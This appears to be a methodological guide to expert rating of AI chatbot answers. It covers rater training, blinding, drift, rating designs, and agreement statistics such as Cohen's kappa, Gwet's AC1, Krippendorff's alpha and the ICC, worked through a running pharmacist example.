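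The reviewers then practise alone. Gu and colleagues put five pilot questions to the five chatbots, and each reviewer scored the 25 answers independently. The researchers used none of the pilot questions in the final 60 and left the practice ratings out of every analysis. Practice answers should be difficult to rate, since raters will agree on easy ones even if the rubric is unclear. Wang and colleagues chose cases such as inappropriate reassurance and incomplete advice about seeing a doctor.

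Next, the group discusses its disagreements. There is rarely time to discuss all of them, so it helps to have a rule for choosing. In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, reviewers discussed an answer if they disagreed about whether it was safe, or if their accuracy or empathy scores were at least two points apart. Gu and colleagues concentrated on the difference between an incomplete answer and a dangerous one. Each reviewer should write down the reason for their rating before anyone speaks, because a junior doctor may otherwise defer to a chief physician.

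The group should write whatever it decides into the rubric, so that experts who missed the meeting can apply it too. In a pilot for *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, Ozcan and Allaf (2026) found that their description of "patient-centeredness" left too much room for interpretation. They added specific signs to look for, such as phrases that invite a shared decision, and counted "just trust your doctor" against an answer. In the pharmacist example, version 1.2 of the rubric might add the sentence "General advice to check with a pharmacist does not count as a warning about blood thinners."

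Finally, the pharmacists should each rate perhaps 20 new answers alone, using the revised rubric, because they will probably agree on the 25 they have just discussed by remembering the discussion. If they still disagree, the rubric may need more work, or they may hold different views that rewording can't resolve, as with the three psychiatrists. Gu and colleagues don't describe such a test. Their reviewers agreed closely in the main ratings, but if they hadn't, fixing the rubric would have meant starting again.

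### Agreement on a convention

One objection to training is that it teaches raters to agree on a convention that may be wrong. In *Teaching raters to see*, a small pilot of rater training in health professions education, agreement among the trained raters was 0.81, but their agreement with an expert's reference ratings was only 0.62. These estimates are imprecise, but they are consistent with raters having partly converged on their own standard.

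Every rating scale needs conventions. No fact about medicine determines whether an answer should lose one point or two for a missing warning, and scores aren't comparable until the raters settle it. I think this justifies having raters agree among themselves on how to read the rubric, but not on questions of fact. If a senior pharmacist wrongly insists that a medicine is safe in pregnancy and the other four raters defer, agreement goes up but the ratings get worse. Raters should settle factual disputes by checking the official product information.

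A researcher can also test for the problem by having the pharmacists rate answers with known errors before and after training, to see whether they find more of the errors or merely agree more. Another test is to give the written rubric to a pharmacist who did not attend the session. If this pharmacist's ratings differ from the group's much more than the group members' ratings differ from each other, the group may be relying on an unwritten convention.

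Discussion after the main ratings can also affect measured agreement. Gu and colleagues locked the independent ratings before the reviewers met to reach a consensus, and calculated agreement from the locked ratings. Agreement calculated after such a meeting would mostly reflect the consensus reached there.

### Blinding raters to the source

*Blinding* means hiding from raters where an output came from. Gu and colleagues removed chatbot names and logos and gave each answer a code. Someone who did no scoring presented the answers in random order.

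Blinding matters because labels that say who wrote a text can change its ratings. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated advice written by people or by a language model, under a label that could be false. The AI-written advice averaged 4.05 for quality and the human-written advice 3.46. But advice labelled as AI-written averaged 3.60, whoever wrote it, and advice labelled as human-written 3.91. If the effects of authorship and labelling are additive, a study with correct labels would find an AI advantage of about 0.28 points instead of 0.59. Automated judges can have the same bias. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), correct labels made both people and language models less likely to choose AI-written literary passages.

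Removing the label often doesn't blind the experts, because the style reveals the source. Krichevsky and colleagues deleted phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and showed the answers as A and B in random order. Their three doctors still identified the chatbot's answer in 69, 70 and 70 of 70 cases. Length alone was a strong clue, as the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' answers 77. The gap was wider in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, where the AI answer had about 290 words and the human one 55.

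Blinding can work if the AI and human texts are similar in style. For *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 imitate a newspaper's psychological advice column and removed signs of AI writing such as bullet points. The 43 clinicians who rated the texts guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. Even so, they rated texts higher for scientific quality when they believed an expert had written them (an average of 3.75, compared with 2.93 for texts they believed to be AI-written).

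That difference may reflect prejudice against AI, or clinicians may have assumed that AI wrote the texts they found poor. Only randomly assigned source labels can separate the two explanations, and some readers don't believe even those. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some participants rejected the stated source because the style didn't match their idea of how people or AI systems write. Recognising AI text doesn't always lower its ratings. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters often identified the AI-written advice and still preferred it.

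Experts find it harder to guess the source of an output when all the outputs come from AI systems. Ozcan and Allaf showed each of their three orthodontists 30 answers and asked which of three models had written them. The orthodontists' accuracy ranged from 38% to 47%, compared with 33% expected by chance. Ozcan and Allaf concluded that the blinding had worked, although 30 guesses per person are too few to rule out some ability to recognize the models.

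Blinding does not remove the effect of style on the scores. In the same study, longer answers scored much higher (a correlation of 0.75), and Gemini's English answers were about twice as long as those of the other two models. After adjustment for length, Gemini's lead in empathy, comprehensiveness and personalisation disappeared. The adjusted comparison isn't obviously fairer, since a longer answer may really be more complete. Editing all the answers to a similar length and format would help with blinding, but the experts would then be rating text that no user sees.

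### Order, fatigue and drift

Raters also change as they work. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) presents a statistical model that allows for two such changes. A score may depend on the previous case, as when a mediocre answer looks good after a terrible one. Raters may also get better or worse at telling good cases from bad ones, through learning or fatigue. A tired pharmacist might give almost everything a 3, which could leave the average unchanged but make the ratings much less informative.

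*Drift* is a gradual change in a rater's strictness, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends monitoring for it. Suppose a pharmacist rates all of system A's answers and then all of system B's, and becomes steadily stricter, by half a point over the 200 answers. The drift lowers A's average by about 0.125 points and B's by about 0.375, so B looks 0.25 points worse because of drift alone. Giving each pharmacist the answers in a different random order spreads the drift across both systems.

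A *repeat set* measures how far raters agree with their own earlier ratings. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), raters gave identical ratings 82% of the time when five questions came up again. Five questions are very few, but the figure is a useful one to work through. If a pharmacist has a settled view of every answer but enters the wrong yes/no mark 10% of the time, two ratings of one answer will match whenever both are right or both are wrong:

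0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Two pharmacists who held identical views and made slips equally often would also match 82% of the time, so a pair that matches on 80% of answers may have almost no real disagreement. But measuring self-agreement does not detect a constant error, such as Pharmacist 2's strictness.

Raters who remember their first rating will seem more consistent than they are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who judged the similarity of two responses saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. They also saw pairs of identical responses, which showed whether they were paying attention. In the pharmacist example, the pharmacist could rate 20 answers from the first day again on the last. If the second scores are lower on average, the pharmacist has become stricter. If some scores rise and others fall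 but the average stays the same, the differences are random error.

### Raters who use AI

A pharmacist might ask a chatbot whether an answer is correct before rating it, or the rating software might display a language model's score first. Either could help a rater catch a mistake, but the ratings would no longer be independent. If all five pharmacists consult the same chatbot, they may all repeat its errors, just as they repeated the errors in the outdated reference sheet.

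Measurements of this effect on people who rate AI outputs are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from a different task, diagnosis, where clinicians often did worse after incorrect AI advice. Some researchers avoid the problem by hiding the AI's scores from the raters, as in *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts*, where three dental experts graded 2,358 short answers.

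If a researcher wants to show suggested scores, a small experiment can measure their influence. The software raises the suggestion by one point for 50 randomly chosen answers and lowers it by one point for another 50. If the pharmacists rate the first 50 answers 0.8 points higher on average, each point of suggestion moved the ratings by 0.4, because the changes to the suggestions differed by two points. The researcher should tell the pharmacists afterwards and have other people rate those 100 answers again.

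Undeclared AI use is harder to detect. The simplest step is to ask raters to record any AI use in a separate column, without penalty. Signs of undeclared use include nearly identical wording in different raters' written reasons, or scores that follow a language model's more closely than those of colleagues. In the study by Chouman and colleagues, Claude Opus scored the explanations about half a point higher than people did, so copied scores might also be unusually generous. These signs are not proof, since a careful expert and a good model will often agree.

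### Crossed, split and linked designs

In a *crossed design*, every expert rates every output, as in the study by Gu and colleagues. All systems then face the same mix of strict and lenient raters. In a *split design*, different experts rate different outputs, which is much cheaper but can confuse a strict rater with a bad output. A *linked design* is a compromise in which most outputs get one rater and some get several. For five pharmacists and 200 answers, the workloads could be:

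| Design | Arrangement | Ratings per pharmacist | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | all five rate all 200 answers | 200 | 1,000 |
| Split | each rates a different 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Linked | all five rate the same 25, and each rates another 35 alone | 60 | 300 |

A smaller example shows what the overlap adds. Here two pharmacists score six answers for accuracy, and the ratings in brackets are extra ones that a split design would not include:

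| Answer | System | Pharmacist 1 | Pharmacist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | |
| 2 | A | 5 | |
| 3 | A | 4 | (3) |
| 4 | B | (4) | 3 |
| 5 | B | | 3 |
| 6 | B | | 4 |

Without the extra ratings, system A averages 4.33 and system B 3.33. A may be a point better, or Pharmacist 2 may be a point stricter. If each rating is the answer's quality minus the rater's strictness, raising both the quality of B's answers and Pharmacist 2's strictness by one point leaves every rating in the table unchanged. No statistical method can distinguish the two explanations from these ratings alone.

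The extra ratings make it possible to compare the pharmacists' strictness. Pharmacist 2 gave both shared answers a score one point lower than Pharmacist 1 did. Adding that point back to B's scores gives 4, 4 and 5, an average of 4.33, and the difference between the systems disappears. Statistical models that correct for strictness, such as the one in *Rating the Raters* (2026), rely on raters having scored some of the same answers.

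Two shared answers are far too few. If the random error in one rating has a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between two pharmacists' ratings of the same answer has a standard deviation of about 1. The standard error of their average difference is about 1/√*n* for *n* shared answers, which is 0.7 points with two answers and 0.2 with 25. The shared answers should come from both systems, in case a pharmacist is strict with only one style of answer. Not every pair of pharmacists has to share answers, because Pharmacist 1 can be compared with Pharmacist 3 through Pharmacist 2, though with more error. But if the panel splits into two groups with no answers in common, there are no shared answers with which to compare the strictness of the two groups.

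A split design can still compare *systems* fairly if each pharmacist rates a random half-and-half mix of A and B, because strictness then lowers both averages equally. Draelos and colleagues did something similar by having one physician rate all four chatbots' answers to a given question. Neither arrangement makes the scores of individual answers comparable. An answer that gets a 3 from a strict pharmacist may be better than one that gets a 4 from a lenient pharmacist, which matters if a developer plans to remove every answer that scores below 4.

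## Measuring agreement on yes/no and category ratings

Once two experts have rated the same outputs, a researcher can count how often they agree. Suppose two of the pharmacists have each marked all 200 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe:

| | Pharmacist 2: unsafe | Pharmacist 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist 1: unsafe | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Pharmacist 1: safe | 6 | 180 | 186 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

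*Percent agreement* is the share of outputs to which both experts gave the same value, here (6 + 180) ÷ 200 = 93%. Almost all of this agreement comes from the 180 answers that both pharmacists marked safe. A colleague who marked every answer safe without reading any would also agree with Pharmacist 1 on 93% of answers, because Pharmacist 1 marked 186 of the 200 safe.

Calculating agreement for each value separately exposes the problem. The two pharmacists used the mark "unsafe" 14 + 12 = 26 times, and 12 of those marks went to answers that the other pharmacist also marked unsafe:

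agreement on unsafe = (2 × 6) ÷ (2 × 6 + 8 + 6) = 12 ÷ 26 = 46%

agreement on safe = (2 × 180) ÷ (2 × 180 + 8 + 6) = 360 ÷ 374 = 96%.

If one pharmacist calls an answer unsafe, the other is slightly more likely to have called it safe. Agreement on unsafe answers is zero for the colleague who reads nothing.

### Cohen's kappa

*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that two raters would reach by chance:

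κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ).

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. To get *p*ₑ, Cohen assumed that each rater keeps their own rate of "unsafe" marks but scatters them over the answers at random. Pharmacist 1 marks 7% of answers unsafe and Pharmacist 2 marks 6%. By chance, both would choose "unsafe" for 0.07 × 0.06 = 0.0042 of the answers and "safe" for 0.93 × 0.94 = 0.8742, which makes *p*ₑ = 0.8784. Then

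κ = (0.93 − 0.8784) ÷ (1 − 0.8784) = 0.0516 ÷ 0.1216 = 0.42.

For Pharmacist 1 and the colleague who reads nothing, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.93, so kappa is 0.

Suppose the pharmacists rate a worse batch, in which about half the answers are dangerous. They agree that 93 answers are unsafe and 93 are safe, and they disagree about 14, again split 8 and 6. Agreement is still 93%, but chance alone would now produce only 50%, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.86.

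Cohen's kappa needs the same two raters throughout, because it estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category. The ratings must also vary, because kappa-type coefficients are 0 ÷ 0, and so undefined, when every score is the same. In *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images and supplement educational research*, Hyeamang, Sekhar and colleagues (2025) piloted a rubric for AI answers about anatomy. They dropped the completeness and coherence fields because the raters' scores on each were identical.

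Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to using each rater's own rate because this can raise kappa when raters disagree systematically. If all 14 disputed answers had been ones that Pharmacist 1 objected to and the other pharmacist did not, kappa would rise from 0.424 to 0.435, although one pharmacist would clearly be more cautious than the other. *Scott's pi*, an older coefficient, uses the average of the two rates (6.5%) and is 0.424 in both cases.

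### PABAK and AC1

The *prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa*, or PABAK, fixes chance agreement at one half, as if each rater tossed a coin:

PABAK = (*p*ₒ − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2*p*ₒ − 1 = 0.86.

The result depends only on percent agreement, so it is 0.86 for both batches of answers. PABAK suits two raters and a yes/no field. For *q* categories, the general version replaces one half with 1 ÷ *q*, and Hayes and Krippendorff point out that unused categories can then raise the result. If the *unsafe* field also offers "cannot judge" and neither pharmacist ever chooses it, 93% agreement gives 0.86 if the analyst counts two categories and 0.90 if they count three. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from the handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, dismisses this objection, arguing that adding dummy categories to improve a result is malpractice. But "cannot judge"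 is a legitimate option even when nobody chooses it, so a researcher should state how many categories the calculation used.

*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but a different *p*ₑ. With π as the average share of "unsafe" marks,

*p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π) = 2 × 0.065 × 0.935 = 0.1216

AC1 = (0.93 − 0.1216) ÷ (1 − 0.1216) = 0.92.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain where this comes from. Gwet assumed that raters guess on some outputs and are certain about the rest. Nobody can observe how many outputs involve a guess, so Gwet estimated the share as 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the marks are evenly split and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. In the pharmacist example, the share is 24%. Guesses between two values match half the time, so chance agreement is 12%. AC1 works for any number of raters. For *q* categories, *p*ₑ is the sum of π(1 −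 π) over the categories, divided by *q* − 1.

### Larger panels and missing ratings

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the calculation to larger panels by counting pairs of raters. Five pharmacists make ten pairs. If three of them mark an answer unsafe and two mark it safe, three pairs agree on "unsafe" and one pair on "safe", so 4 of the 10 pairs agree. In general, if an output has *m* ratings and *n*ₖ of them fall in category *k*, its agreement is

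Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) ÷ (*m*(*m* − 1)).

The average over all outputs is *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ is the sum of the squared shares of the categories. Suppose five pharmacists rate the 200 answers like this:

| "Unsafe" marks | Answers | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 10 of 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 6 of 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 of 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 of 10 |

Average agreement is (173 × 1 + 17 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4) ÷ 200 = 0.936. The pharmacists gave 65 of their 1,000 marks (6.5%) as "unsafe", so *p*ₑ = 0.065² + 0.935² = 0.878 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.47. A researcher who instead counted the answers on which all five agreed would report 86.5%. That figure tends to fall as a panel grows, so "percent agreement" needs a definition whenever there are more than two raters.

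Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Its calculation doesn't depend on who gave which rating, so different pharmacists can rate different answers, as long as every answer gets the same number of ratings.

*Krippendorff's alpha* drops that last condition. It compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short version for two raters and a yes/no field. The pharmacists' table has 400 ratings, 26 of them "unsafe" and 374 "safe", and 14 answers on which the pharmacists disagree:

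α = 1 − (400 − 1) × 14 ÷ (26 × 374) = 0.43.

When some ratings are missing, alpha uses every output that has at least two ratings. Each pair of ratings gets a weight of 1 ÷ (*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of ratings the output has, so an output with five ratings counts for five and one with two counts for two.

This makes alpha suit the linked design, though only the 25 shared answers contribute to it. If 6.5% of answers are unsafe, one or two of those 25 will be, far too few to show whether the pharmacists recognise danger. Adding answers that look dangerous to the shared set would help, but chance-corrected coefficients from such a set do not apply to the ordinary mix of answers. For this reason, Hayes and Krippendorff want the shared outputs to be close to a random sample of the data.

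### Ordered categories

The coefficients so far treat every disagreement alike. On the *severity* field, however, "moderate" against "severe" is a smaller disagreement than "none" against "severe". *Weighted kappa*, which Banerjee et al. (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, trace to a 1968 paper by Cohen, gives each pair of values a weight *w* for how far apart they are:

weighted κ = 1 − (sum of *w* × observed share) ÷ (sum of *w* × share expected by chance).

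Linear weights are 1, 2 and 3 for values one, two and three steps apart. Quadratic weights are 1, 4 and 9. Suppose two pharmacists rate the severity of 100 answers:

| | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 40 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Mild** | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| **Moderate** | 2 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| **Severe** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Two experts agree exactly on 68 of 100 answers, are one step apart on 28 and two steps apart on 4. By chance, 32% of answers would be one step apart, 24% two steps and 10% three. Ordinary kappa is 0.52. With linear weights it is 1 − 0.36 ÷ 1.10 = 0.67, and with quadratic weights 1 − 0.44 ÷ 2.18 = 0.80. The same ratings produce all three values, so "kappa = 0.80" means little unless the researcher names the weights. Researchers should choose the weights before the analysis. Quadratic weights are hard to justify if confusing "moderate" with "severe"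 would change what a developer does with the answer.

Alpha handles ordered values through its distance function. In a worked example by Krippendorff, four observers assign one of five values to each of twelve items, with a few ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 when the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 when they are treated as ranks and 0.85 when they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

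The weighting isn't always obvious from published figures. Two of the anatomists in the study by Hyeamang and colleagues agreed on 90.0% of their three-point accuracy ratings and had a Gwet coefficient of 0.912. An unweighted Gwet coefficient can't exceed percent agreement, so this one was presumably weighted to give partial credit for near misses.

The table below lists the designs that each coefficient fits and its value for the two pharmacists' 200 answers:

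| Coefficient | Raters | Missing ratings | Ordered values | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | the same two | drops outputs without both ratings | no | 0.42 |
| Weighted kappa | the same two | drops outputs without both ratings | yes | 0.42 |
| PABAK | two, or an average over pairs | drops outputs without both ratings | no | 0.86 |
| Fleiss' kappa | two or more, can change | needs equal numbers of ratings | no | 0.42 |
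| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more, can change | allowed | yes | 0.43 |
| Gwet's AC1 | two or more, can change | allowed in extended versions | through AC2, a weighted version | 0.92 |

### The dispute over rare categories

One table of marks thus gives a kappa of 0.42 and an AC1 of 0.92, and statisticians disagree about which is the better description.

Critics of kappa object to its estimate that chance alone would produce 88% agreement. That figure assumes that both pharmacists marked all 200 answers without regard to their content. Most of the answers were plainly harmless, and the pharmacists agreed on them because they had read them. AgreeStat's chapter argues that Cohen's formula for chance agreement has no particular meaning unless the two sets of ratings are independent, which they are not when the raters are competent. The correction also magnifies the effect of each disagreement.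 Fourteen disputed answers out of 200 lower kappa by 0.14 in the balanced batch and by 0.58 in the ordinary one. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, co-written by Gwet, gives examples from psychiatry. Four pairs of clinicians agreed in 88% to 100% of cases on whether patients had schizoid personality disorder. The lowest kappa was 0.565 and the lowest AC1 was 0.757, and the paper treats the AC1 values as the better match for the clinicians' agreement.

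Vach and Gerke defend kappa. If two raters each choose the common value for 90% of outputs, they must agree on at least 80% of outputs, even if they never agree on the rare value. In that worst case, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. The colleague who marks everything safe is another example. This colleague's agreement with Pharmacist 1 is 0.92 by AC1 and 0.86 by PABAK, the same as for Pharmacist 2, who read all 200 answers. AC1 and PABAK do not distinguish a pharmacist from someone who read nothing, so neither can be good evidence that two people recognise the same dangers.

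Kappa depends on how common each category is as well as on the raters' skill. Suppose two pharmacists each catch 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 3% of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half the answers are unsafe, their kappa will be about 0.76. If 5% are unsafe, it will be about 0.53. A lower kappa therefore doesn't show that one panel is worse than another if the two panels rated different material.

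But the marks have also become less trustworthy. When half the answers are unsafe, only 3% of a pharmacist's "unsafe" marks are false alarms. When 5% of the answers are unsafe, the share of false alarms rises to 39%, because there are so many more safe answers to flag by mistake. An analysis uses these marks, so a low kappa on a safety field is worth taking seriously even if the pharmacists' skill hasn't changed. This is the yes/no version of the fall in reliability when raters score a batch of nearly equal answers.

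AC1 is easier to defend if the goal is to measure how often two marks match on a typical answer. Percent agreement also measures this, and more people understand it.

### What to report for a safety field

The most useful thing to publish is the table of four counts, because readers can calculate every coefficient from it. For a larger panel, the equivalent is the number of answers that received zero, one, two or more "unsafe" marks. Next come agreement on unsafe answers and agreement on safe answers, since missing a dangerous answer and flagging a harmless one have different costs. Kappa can follow for two fixed raters, or alpha for a panel with gaps, with a confidence interval. For the pharmacists, a report might read:

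> Two pharmacists rated 200 answers. They agreed that 6 were unsafe and 180 were safe. They disagreed on the other 14, of which Pharmacist 1 marked 8 unsafe and Pharmacist 2 marked 6 unsafe. Agreement was 46% on unsafe answers and 96% on safe answers, and kappa was 0.42 overall.

PABAK or AC1 can be reported alongside kappa but shouldn't replace it. A researcher who calculates all of them and reports only the highest can make agreement on almost any safety field look good. If agreement on unsafe answers is poor, the written reasons for the 14 disputed marks will help more than another coefficient, because they show whether the pharmacists missed something or read the rubric differently.

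### Ten physicians and 200 questions

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* shows the effect of a rare category in real ratings. Ten physicians all rated answers from five language models to the same core set of 200 questions. They marked each answer correct or incorrect, or left it unjudged if they lacked the expertise. They worked alone and had no joint training session.

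The researchers compared all 45 pairs of physicians, separately for each model's answers. Average agreement ranged from 80.1% to 89.1% across models. The mean kappa was 0.61 and the mean PABAK 0.68. Percent agreement and kappa ranked the answers from two of the models in opposite order. The physicians agreed most often, at 89.1%, on the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that got only 13.6% of the questions right, and their kappa on those answers was 0.62. On the answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B, they agreed less often, at 82.9%, but their kappa was higher, at 0.66.

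Two features of the study may have raised these figures. The physicians could see a reference answer from the flashcards that supplied the questions, which gave them a common starting point. The calculations also left out any pair in which one physician had declined to judge, and physicians declined more often on hard questions, with a median rate of 13.7% for the hardest group and 2.7% for the easiest. Readers can therefore infer little from the remaining pairs about agreement on answers that physicians found too difficult to judge. However, the researchers chose most of the questions because no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, which may have made the set harder to mark than usual and so lowered agreement.

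Agreement was much lower on whether a question was easy, medium or hard (an alpha of 0.21), probably in part because of the instructions. The physicians judged correctness using written definitions and examples, including how to treat a vague answer, but judged difficulty only by their own impression. A neurologist and a paediatrician could well find different questions hard.

### A confidence interval by resampling

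Kappa for the two pharmacists depends heavily on the 20 answers that at least one of them marked unsafe, so another 200 answers from the same chatbots could give quite a different value. A *bootstrap* estimates how different by drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. Draw 200 answers at random from the 200, returning each one before the next draw. Some answers will appear twice or more and others not at all. Every answer brings both pharmacists' marks with it.
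2. Calculate kappa for the new set.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the limits of a 95% confidence interval.

For the pharmacists' table, the interval is roughly 0.15 to 0.65 for kappa, about 20% to 68% for agreement on unsafe answers, and about 89% to 96% for percent agreement. Percent agreement looks precise because most of the answers it counts were never in doubt. To narrow the other two intervals, the researcher needs more unsafe answers. Only 6.5% of answers are unsafe, so the researcher would have to rate many more answers in total.

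Each resample should consist of whole outputs rather than single ratings, because the ratings of one output belong together. If several outputs respond to the same question, it should consist of whole questions, as in the German researchers' 1,000 repetitions. Hayes and Krippendorff instead resample pairs of ratings. In their example, up to five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles, and alpha was 0.76 with an interval of 0.71 to 0.81. Five ratings of one article make ten overlapping pairs, so treating the pairs as independent probably makes this interval too narrow.

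An interval computed by resampling outputs also applies only to the experts who took part, so it doesn't account for how much agreement could change with two other pharmacists.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often translate kappa into words with a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| below 0 | poor |
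| 0 to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them to help discuss one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. By these labels, the pharmacists' agreement is "moderate" when measured by kappa, with an interval from "slight" to "substantial", and "almost perfect" when measured by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue against using these labels for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa and often much higher.

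The other common thresholds, 0.800 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones, come from Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*. Hayes and Krippendorff say the minimum depends on the research problem. For the newspaper articles, they estimate a 1% chance that the true alpha is below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it is below 0.80, so the same ratings are good enough for a purpose that requires 0.70 and "serious trouble" for one that requires 0.80.

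A cut-off also doesn't account for how an analyst will use the ratings. The German physicians' alpha of 0.60 is below 0.667, but it measures agreement between individual physicians, and the study used the panel's majority view as its reference label. When the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average kappa was 0.71. Even the two pharmacists' kappa of 0.42 could be adequate for a developer who wants a list of answers to recheck, since the list can include all 20 answers that either pharmacist flagged.

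A high coefficient can be just as misleading. In the balanced batch, all 14 disputed answers could have come from system B, with only Pharmacist 1 marking them unsafe. Kappa would still be 0.86, which is "almost perfect" and clears the 0.800 threshold. Yet Pharmacist 1 would put system B's unsafe rate 14 percentage points higher than Pharmacist 2 would, while the two would agree on every answer from system A. If the real difference between the systems were 10 points, the choice of pharmacist could decide which system looks safer.

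## Measuring agreement on scales and finding where disagreement comes from

A single coefficient shows how much experts disagree but not why, so the analyst can't tell whether to correct for a strict rater, rewrite the rubric or hire more experts. When experts rate on a scale, such as accuracy from 1 to 5, the analyst can split the variation in ratings by cause and measure each part.

### Splitting the variation

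Suppose Pharmacists 3, 4 and 5 each score all 200 answers for accuracy. In the usual model, which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive step by step, every score is a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the answer + effect of the rater + residual.

Pharmacist 3's scores average 4.12 and the other two pharmacists' scores average 3.80 and 3.48, so the overall average is 3.80 and Pharmacist 3 scores 0.32 points above it. One answer gets a 5 from Pharmacist 3 and a 3 and a 4 from the others. These scores average 4.00, so the effect of this answer is +0.20. The model predicts that Pharmacist 3 will give the answer 3.80 + 0.20 + 0.32 = 4.32. The residual is 5 − 4.32 = 0.68.

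The *variance components* are the variances of the three effects. To estimate them, the analyst works backwards from the residual:

1. *Residual.* Square all 600 residuals, add them up and divide by (200 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 398. Suppose the result is 0.60.
2. *Answers.* The 200 answer averages have a variance of 0.50. Part of this is residual error, which averaging over three pharmacists reduces to 0.60 ÷ 3 = 0.20. The other 0.30 comes from differences between answers.
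3. *Raters.* The three pharmacists' averages have a variance of about 0.10. Residual error contributes only 0.60 ÷ 200 = 0.003 of this, so nearly all of it is strictness.

The residual is the largest component, and it has two sources. Pharmacist 3 may have a settled opinion that this answer deserves a 5, or may have misread the answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICCDesign* that these two sources can't be separated when each rater scores each output only once.

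### Absolute agreement and consistency

The *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC, is an estimate of reliability calculated from these components. It has several versions, which count different things as error. For *absolute agreement*, a difference in strictness is an error:

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.60) = 0.30.

For *consistency*, it is not:

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.60) = 0.33.

If one pharmacist rates three answers 2, 3 and 4 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, consistency is a perfect 1 but absolute agreement is 0.67.

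Consistency is enough if a researcher only wants to rank the answers and the same pharmacists rate all of them. A developer who removes every answer below 4 needs absolute agreement, because more answers would fall below 4 with a strict pharmacist than with a lenient one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) uses absolute agreement for a similar reason, because the judges in a benchmark need to give the same score and not just the same ranking.

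Both versions can also be calculated for the average of several raters. Averaging over *k* raters divides the rater and residual components by *k*. For three pharmacists, absolute agreement is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.033 + 0.20) = 0.56 and consistency is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60.

Statistical software labels these versions with numbers. The first number stands for the design and the second shows whether the coefficient describes one rating or an average of *k*:

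| Form | Design | One rating | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,*k*) | different raters for each output | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,*k*) | same raters throughout, absolute agreement | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,*k*) | same raters throughout, consistency | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The values in the first row assume that a separate random selection of pharmacists rated each answer. Applying the ICC(1,1) formula to the ratings of Pharmacists 3, 4 and 5, who scored every answer, would give 0.28, which estimates neither absolute agreement nor consistency. Liljequist and colleagues suggest calculating all three single-rating forms. If the three values are nearly equal, the raters are about equally strict. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, the raters differ in strictness, and a researcher should report both values.

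Three pharmacists are too few to measure well how much pharmacists differ in strictness. The 95% confidence interval for the rater component runs from about 0.03 to about 4, so absolute agreement among pharmacists in general could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.32. Narrowing the confidence interval substantially would require more pharmacists, because scoring more answers would have little effect.

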